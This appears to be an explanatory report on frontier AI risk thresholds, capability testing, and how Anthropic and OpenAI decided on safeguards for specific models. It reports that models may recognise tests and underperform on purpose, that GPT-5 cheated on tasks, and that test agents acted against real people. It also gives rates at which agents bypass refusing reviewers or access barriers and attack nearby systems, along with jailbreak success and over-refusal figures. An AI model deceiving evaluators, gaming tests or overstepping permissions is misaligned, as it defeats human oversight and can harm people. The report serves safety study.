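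Koessler and colleagues add that companies should express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn against including competitors' expected releases in the baseline, since each company could then justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be.

### The dispute over numerical limits

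Regulators in other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues also describe two limits in the UK nuclear industry, which apply to the yearly risk that a plant will kill a given member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between such limits, operators commonly have to reduce it until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

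Some limits become stricter as accidents get larger. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, but 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. Limits for large accidents vary widely between industries and countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

The main objection to similar limits for AI is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough to apply them. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare or have never happened. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A company can also exploit the uncertainty by choosing assumptions that keep its estimate below the limit.

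These difficulties are especially severe in biology. Researchers can check some estimates about hacking against records of real attacks, but Anterola and colleagues point out that no comparable record exists for sophisticated biological attacks. They concluded that they could not yet set a numerical biological threshold. Righetti's 1.0% estimate, for example, has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, so it cannot clearly show whether a limit within that range has been exceeded.

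Supporters of numerical limits reply that capability thresholds require the same judgement but leave it unstated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a company without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that an implicit tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. In the worked example, a developer whose safeguards remove 90% of the increase has accepted 0.004 extra attacks a year, even if it never calculated that figure.

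Stating a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a valuable model is ready, that whatever risk remains is acceptable. It lets the company check whether it treats different dangers consistently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that companies tend to ask whether an ability could cause great harm but neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict or too lax.

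The supporters can point to nuclear power and aviation, where *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives rigorous modelling part of the credit for large safety gains. But those industries test parts and record failures in large numbers, and their main hazards do not come from an intelligent opponent who adapts. Where experts cannot agree on a probability, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities that express their uncertainty.

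Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, in which companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds and then base most decisions on those thresholds. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, instead of being automatically blocked from releasing the model. To discourage convenient estimates, a company could ask separate assessors to judge each step of an attack without asking any of them to estimate the total risk.

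This seems the most defensible use of the numbers at present. Their uncertainty is a strong reason not to treat an estimate as a pass mark, but a weaker reason not to write it down, because written estimates show which assumption drives a disagreement and therefore what researchers should measure next.

### Why thresholds sit below the point of danger

A developer that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will act too late. Its testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, and attackers may later find better methods or connect the model to better tools. Some safeguards, particularly strong security for the model's weights, take a long time to build. Bengio and colleagues list safety buffers among the tools commonly used in other safety-critical industries.

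Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, that testing may understate its ability by 10 points, and that scores rise by 2 points a month. (These numbers are invented too.) If the safeguards take four months to build, the developer needs to start when the score reaches

80 − 10 − (4 × 2) = 62

Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. Developers can often predict roughly how capable a planned model will be, so they can prepare the safeguards before they need them and before they face pressure to launch.

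A wider margin means more false alarms, in which the developer restricts a model that would have done no serious harm. How wide to make it depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with missing a dangerous model. Koessler and colleagues favour larger margins for harms that are severe or irreversible. By that reasoning, a developer needs a larger margin before publishing weights than before opening a service that it can shut down.

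### Who should decide what is tolerable

Experts can estimate how often an attack would succeed, but how much risk people should accept is a moral and political question. Regulators outside AI have answered it in several ways. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as driving, and many copy limits from other industries. A few weigh risks against benefits. Maritime regulators used airline revenues to measure the benefits of flying, and from that worked out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death. This method would suit AI poorly, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

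Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both conclude that governments should set the limits. A company profits from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so it has an incentive to tolerate too much risk. A regulator can also consult the public and add up risks across the industry. If ten companies each allow themselves 0.001 extra attacks a year, the public faces 0.01, and no single company is responsible for the total.

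One practical obstacle is that a regulator would need enough expertise to check each company's estimates, and might have to make its own. Another is that competition between countries discourages strict limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has displaced the question "How safe is safe enough?" and led governments to accept weaker safety standards. It points out that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, developed his methods for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union.

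Until governments act, companies will keep making these decisions. Campos and colleagues ask them to publish their risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A published figure would at least let people outside the company object before a release.

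## How developers test whether a model has reached a threshold

Developers can't directly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because the test would produce a weapon. They use substitutes instead, starting with quick tests that a computer can mark and moving on to slower ones that need experts or volunteers. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, are among the most fully documented. They also show how a company decides what to do when the results are inconclusive.

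### From quick tests to a written decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had examined in full. A model qualified if its scores had improved as much as they would with four times the training computation, or if six months of better fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods had accumulated. Other models needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for it.

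For the full assessment, Anthropic used two kinds of test. A rule-out test is easy enough that a model is probably not dangerous if it fails. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it is a sign of real danger, and it usually requires a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, which are much simpler to run.

The quickest tests were sets of questions. In one, the Virology Capabilities Test, a model must pick every correct statement about a laboratory problem and none of the incorrect ones. Human experts average 22.1%. Anthropic then set two longer tasks, in which the model used software tools to design genetic sequences and laboratory procedures for acquiring a virus. A score below 50% counted towards ruling the threshold out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant that Anthropic needed more evidence.

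Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte then red-teamed the models over three days, questioning them as an attacker might. They used their own judgment, not a pass mark, to write an opinion on whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk.

Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that the risk would stay acceptable if a model's users scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the internet-only group, and that a fivefold difference would add significant risk.

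| Test | Counts towards ruling out | Counts towards ruling in | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Below 50% | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Planning trial, compared with internet only | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |

These marks do not cleanly separate the two models. Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task. Its result of 2.53 in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the 2.8 limit to be reassuring.

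That caution was reasonable for such a small trial. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet group had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have reached 2.8. The ratio could not have reached the upper mark of five, because with the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

In the last step, staff had to argue in a written "Capability Report" that the model was far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy decided whether staff had shown this. If the two executives chose to release the model, they first had to share the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

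### Elicitation

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if testers did not try hard to bring out the most it can do, an effort called elicitation. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed that an attacker might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so its staff had to test versions without safety training. If they tested only versions with safety training, they could mistake a refusal for an inability.

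The testers also gave the models search and biology software, let them reason at length, and rewrote prompts after studying failed runs. The number of attempts matters as well. If a model solves a task in 25% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, or 76%

Anthropic allowed the model five attempts when scoring it on virology. This suits a threat model in which the attacker can recognise a good answer, but it overstates how much the model would help a novice who can't.

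Removing a model's safeguards does not always improve its test scores. On the first virology task, the finished models scored higher than the versions without safeguards, so testing only those versions would have understated the danger.

Good elicitation takes time, which limits how often a company can do it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It had also finished one round three days after its three-month deadline, because staff were improving their elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. However, this means a model already in use can go longer without a new test while people find better ways to use it.

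### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's planning trial measured what people could write, but making a virus also requires handling cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public attempt to measure that practical skill.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

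The participants had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

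The researchers' main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether participants completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

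Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

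Records of how participants used the models suggest why the effect was small. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. About 40% of participants in the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

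The trial had too few participants to answer its research question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore cannot show whether a novice could carry out a whole project, with or without a model.

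In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Opus 4 wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those written without it. In the laboratory trial, people with Opus 4 and several other models did perhaps 1.4 times as well as people without them. The trials measured different things, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a written plan is a poor guide to laboratory success.

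Computer-based trials are cheaper than laboratory trials and can cover more subjects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of questions and computing tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Such a trial shows whether novices can get correct answers out of a model, which many laboratory participants struggled to do, but not whether they could use those answers in physical laboratory work.

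### From "has reached" to "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold if staff could not show that it was sufficiently far below it. The company could not wait for proof that the model had reached the threshold before adding safeguards.

The rule makes sense because quick tests are much better at clearing a model than at convicting it. Suppose that testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, that every dangerous model would pass a certain knowledge test, and that 60% of harmless models would pass it too. (These numbers are invented.) If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to zero. If it passes, the chance becomes

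0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.29, or 29%

When a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, developers can no longer use that test to rule out the risk, but the result is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Stronger evidence requires a trial with people, which takes months. Anthropic anticipated in its policy that there might be a substantial period when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

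### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, all its models ran under ASL-2, the baseline. Its policy required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help relative to the tools available in 2023.

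Before Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved at tasks related to biological weapons, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic then decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

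In testing, Opus 4 scored higher on the virology tasks and in the planning trial, and some of the outside specialists found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The Deloitte team saw substantially more risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 still performed poorly in other essential parts of that process and made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3 while it continued testing. It did rule out the next level, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

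Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold. It said it wanted them to work before they were needed and expected to find faults that it could correct only by using them. Determining whether a model has reached a threshold also takes longer as models get closer to it, so waiting for an answer would have meant delaying the release or running the model under the weaker safeguards in the meantime.

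The new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and aimed to stop long, detailed assistance more than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

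A precautionary decision is easier to defend because it can be reversed. A false alarm would have meant some extra computation and some wrongly blocked scientists, while the harm from a missed danger could have been irreversible. The same reasoning would be harder to act on if the required safeguard were a year-long pause in training.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The Virology Capabilities Test was saturated by May 2025, when even Sonnet 3.7 outscored the human experts. Anthropic had planned to treat the experts' average score as a warning mark, but a model it considered safe had already exceeded that score.

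Saturation also affects tests of how well models work without supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, is expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less, leaving few that could challenge the newest models.

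Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had reached it. Cotra, who works at METR, added that for many of the longest tasks, the human completion time had been guessed rather than measured.

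METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, time horizons nearly triple in six months, the interval that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed between full tests. A set of tasks that takes a year to build may be close to saturated by the time it is finished.

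Longer tasks alone do not solve the problem, because much of the work that matters for automated AI research has no set answers to check against. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. The staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but such tests need expert markers, who are slower than automated scoring and may disagree. METR can therefore most precisely measure the abilities that are easiest to check, which may not be the ones that determine whether AI research speeds up.

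### Models that recognise a test

Testers also have to consider whether a model's results make it look safer than it is. In a capability test, a model might deliberately underperform, for instance to avoid restrictions. In an alignment test, which examines how a model chooses to behave, it might behave better than it would in ordinary use.

OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model believes a test scenario is real, and they need separate evidence that suspicion does not change its behaviour. Noticing a test does not by itself show that a model has hidden an ability or changed its behaviour. A model might suspect a test and carry on as before. It might also be just as suspicious in ordinary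 use, in which case its behaviour in tests could still be a fair sample.

One way to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. METR then asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about the model, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

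This check works only while the written reasoning is informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent are weakening in the models it tests before release. In the technical study behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A developer that relies on a model's reasoning to show that the model tried its best may lose that evidence just as the question becomes more important.

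More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests and should bring out more of their ability, but they can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during hacking tests because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests in response. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and that it could resume most of its evaluations by October. Cutting agents off from the internet makes a test safer, but it may also make the test easier to recognise, and the results may understate what an attacker could achieve.

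### Buffers, outside testers and real use

A safety buffer allows for some of these errors, but only if the developer can estimate their size. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but the company admitted in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. Under its 2025 policy, the company asked staff for informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next round of tests. These forecasts are better than none, but a buffer based on them may be too small for a sudden jump in ability.

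Outside testers can bring knowledge that a company lacks. For example, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test for nuclear and radiological risks, and receives only high-level results because the details are secret. Outside testers also have less stake in the results, although they usually depend on the company for access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, so it could draw on real work as well as test tasks. Newsroom America says the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. That would matter because Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence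 METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's overall conclusions.

Evidence from real use avoids some weaknesses of artificial tests, since developers don't have to guess whether a test task resembles real work. It works better for gradual changes, such as faster research, than for rare catastrophes. A company can respond after watching its own research speed up over several months, but it cannot wait for the first successful biological attack to find out whether a model was dangerous.

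### Judgement instead of a fixed score

As tests have become less decisive, developers have come to rely more on the judgement of the people who interpret them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

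Two weeks later, in a statement accompanying a rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies had not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Hong and colleagues' trial has the same difficulty, since it ended in August 2025 and they published it the following February.

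Anthropic added safeguards despite the ambiguity, because the "cannot rule out" rule covers such cases. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it acknowledged that its own uncertainty weakened the case for asking them to.

Using judgement lets a company weigh evidence that no single score captures, as Anthropic did when it treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. It also gives more discretion to a company that profits from the release. A fixed score limits that discretion only while the test behind it still works, and a company may drop a saturated test for good reasons or because dropping it is convenient. Outsiders can tell which only if the company explains in writing why it dropped the test and what evidence it used instead.

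## What a developer does once a threshold is reached

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had faced the same kind of inconclusive result with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its finding. The material it published during and after those weeks is one of the fullest public accounts of how a developer gets from such a finding to a release.

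### From a finding to a release

The work breaks down into eight steps, though developers often run several of them at once.

1. Restrict access. The company limits which staff can run the model, and which tools and networks the model can reach.
2. Specify the safeguards. Staff list the ways the ability could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure them and what result is good enough.
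3. Build the safeguards and attack them, using the company's own testers, outside specialists and automated attackers.
4. Estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
5. Write the safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that this remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Decide whether to release the model, delay it or add safeguards.
7. Release in stages, usually starting with trusted users or with the riskiest functions closed to the public.
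8. Reassess when somebody finds a new jailbreak, the model gains new tools or an incident exposes a weak safeguard.

Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged AI developers to write safety cases and suggested that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

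In a safety case, each piece of evidence has to support a particular claim, which isn't required of a collection of test results. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is an internal Safeguards Report. It must list the known routes to severe harm, match each to safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk.

The framework lists claims staff can use to argue that each route to harm is closed. For a malicious user, they can argue that the user can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch the misuse before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, they can argue that it can't cause the harm on its own, that its values or its obedience to instructions will hold in new situations, that overseers will stop it, or that its permissions don't let it do damage.

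OpenAI requires layered defences for the security of its most dangerous models. Its framework has no similar rule for misuse or misalignment, where one sound claim per route to harm is enough. The company still used several layers for Astra.

### Who recommends, decides and oversees

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

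The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, limits members to one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The company states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board is therefore the only body in this arrangement that can stop a chief executive who wants to release a model. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

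Before recommending a release, the group must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If it isn't, it can ask for more tests or propose different conditions. The group also considers what other companies' models already make possible. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without one.

### High and Critical

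OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing such harm. It is at the Critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of a new way of causing it, one with no ready precedent. OpenAI applies these definitions to three fields.

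| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
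| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. The biological rating was a precaution. Astra exceeded the company's warning mark on three of four tests, two of which OpenAI thinks may now be too easy to be useful.

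### The Astra chronology

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold |
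| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research systems, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It had separately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

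OpenAI staff reached their conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its weights and monitored all its tool use. It also told the US government, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said it did so voluntarily.

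The large training run was for future versions of Astra, so the model customers received in September did not depend on it. OpenAI held this run back longer than the others while it set higher standards for the systems the run would use. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when the company confirmed the Critical rating.

### Did the framework require OpenAI to halt?

If a model has Critical cyber ability, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

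Taken literally, the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has written down an adequate standard. The other passage then governs whether the company has met it. The wording sets no minimum length for the halt and doesn't require an outside body to agree that the standard is adequate.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that fell short of its new controls, and by 18 August some Astra training and tests were running under those controls. Axios nonetheless described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to a pause. Fortune added that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

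The two-week pause probably wasn't the halt that the framework describes. In its September account, OpenAI says it paused after the Hugging Face incident because of weaknesses in its training systems. If the pause began soon after OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, it was nearly over when staff reached their conclusion about Astra. The selective stoppages of 7 August and the longer delay to the large run match the framework more closely.

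Whether these were enough depends on when the duty begins and what counts as specifying a standard, and the text leaves both open. On 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical ability, and by the time it confirmed the rating, the large run had been going for four days. The framework has an appendix of example safeguards for High models but nothing comparable for Critical ones. OpenAI described its new requirements in blog posts but did not publish them as a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with its conduct.

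On a strict reading, OpenAI did not do what it had said it would, because development continued while it was still working out the standard. On a looser reading, stopping the work that lacked adequate controls served the same purpose. The looser reading is reasonable as safety engineering, since testing the safeguards requires a running model, but it fits the meaning of "halt" less well. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it had not done so when Astra reached that level.

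### The evidence that Astra is Critical

Much of the evidence comes from tests that require a model to exploit a software flaw. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Astra scored 100%, though memory may have contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

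OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This makes memory an unlikely explanation for its success. But the test covers a single piece of software, and the model began with information about where to look.

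The most direct evidence comes from two long trials on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas. In the first trial, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In the other trial, it started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

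In these trials, Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, so the results don't show what it could do against a system whose code is secret. The trials also covered two targets, while the definition of Critical refers to "many". In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

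Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the tasks at least once, while Sol solved six, and that Astra's average success rate was 59%, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. Irregular also estimated that, across all its tests, each success cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming that both models have the same price per token.

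Irregular ran these offensive tests in sandboxes without public internet access, so the results don't directly show how Astra would perform against a company's live systems. The September designation was therefore partly a judgement about what the evidence suggested, and it erred on the side of caution.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat OpenAI's models, which helps explain the older model's low score, so neither percentage estimates how often a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so training on prompts from the same attacker doesn't explain all of the improvement.

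The test also left out the classifiers and other protections around the finished product. It measures one layer. On that layer alone, 8.5% of the prompts still worked, and if ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59, or 59%

Cybersecurity was also the weakest of the five categories that OpenAI reported. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the jailbreaks in the biological and violent categories, so its refusals were least dependable in the one field where OpenAI rated it Critical. (The sets of prompts may differ in difficulty.)

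Tests of the whole system are more useful for deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's automated attackers, which could see the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which include how many forbidden tasks a jailbreak unlocks and how much ability the model loses under it. Narrower failures could still exist, and OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist too.

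For biological requests, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. It has not published a figure for how often both miss the same request.

The stricter safeguards also block more legitimate requests. In a test by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

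### Respect for boundaries

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would stay within its permissions when nobody had asked it to do harm. The first three tests in the table used each model's highest reasoning effort setting.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer that has refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
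| Attacks a nearby system when its assigned hacking task is too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Receives a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

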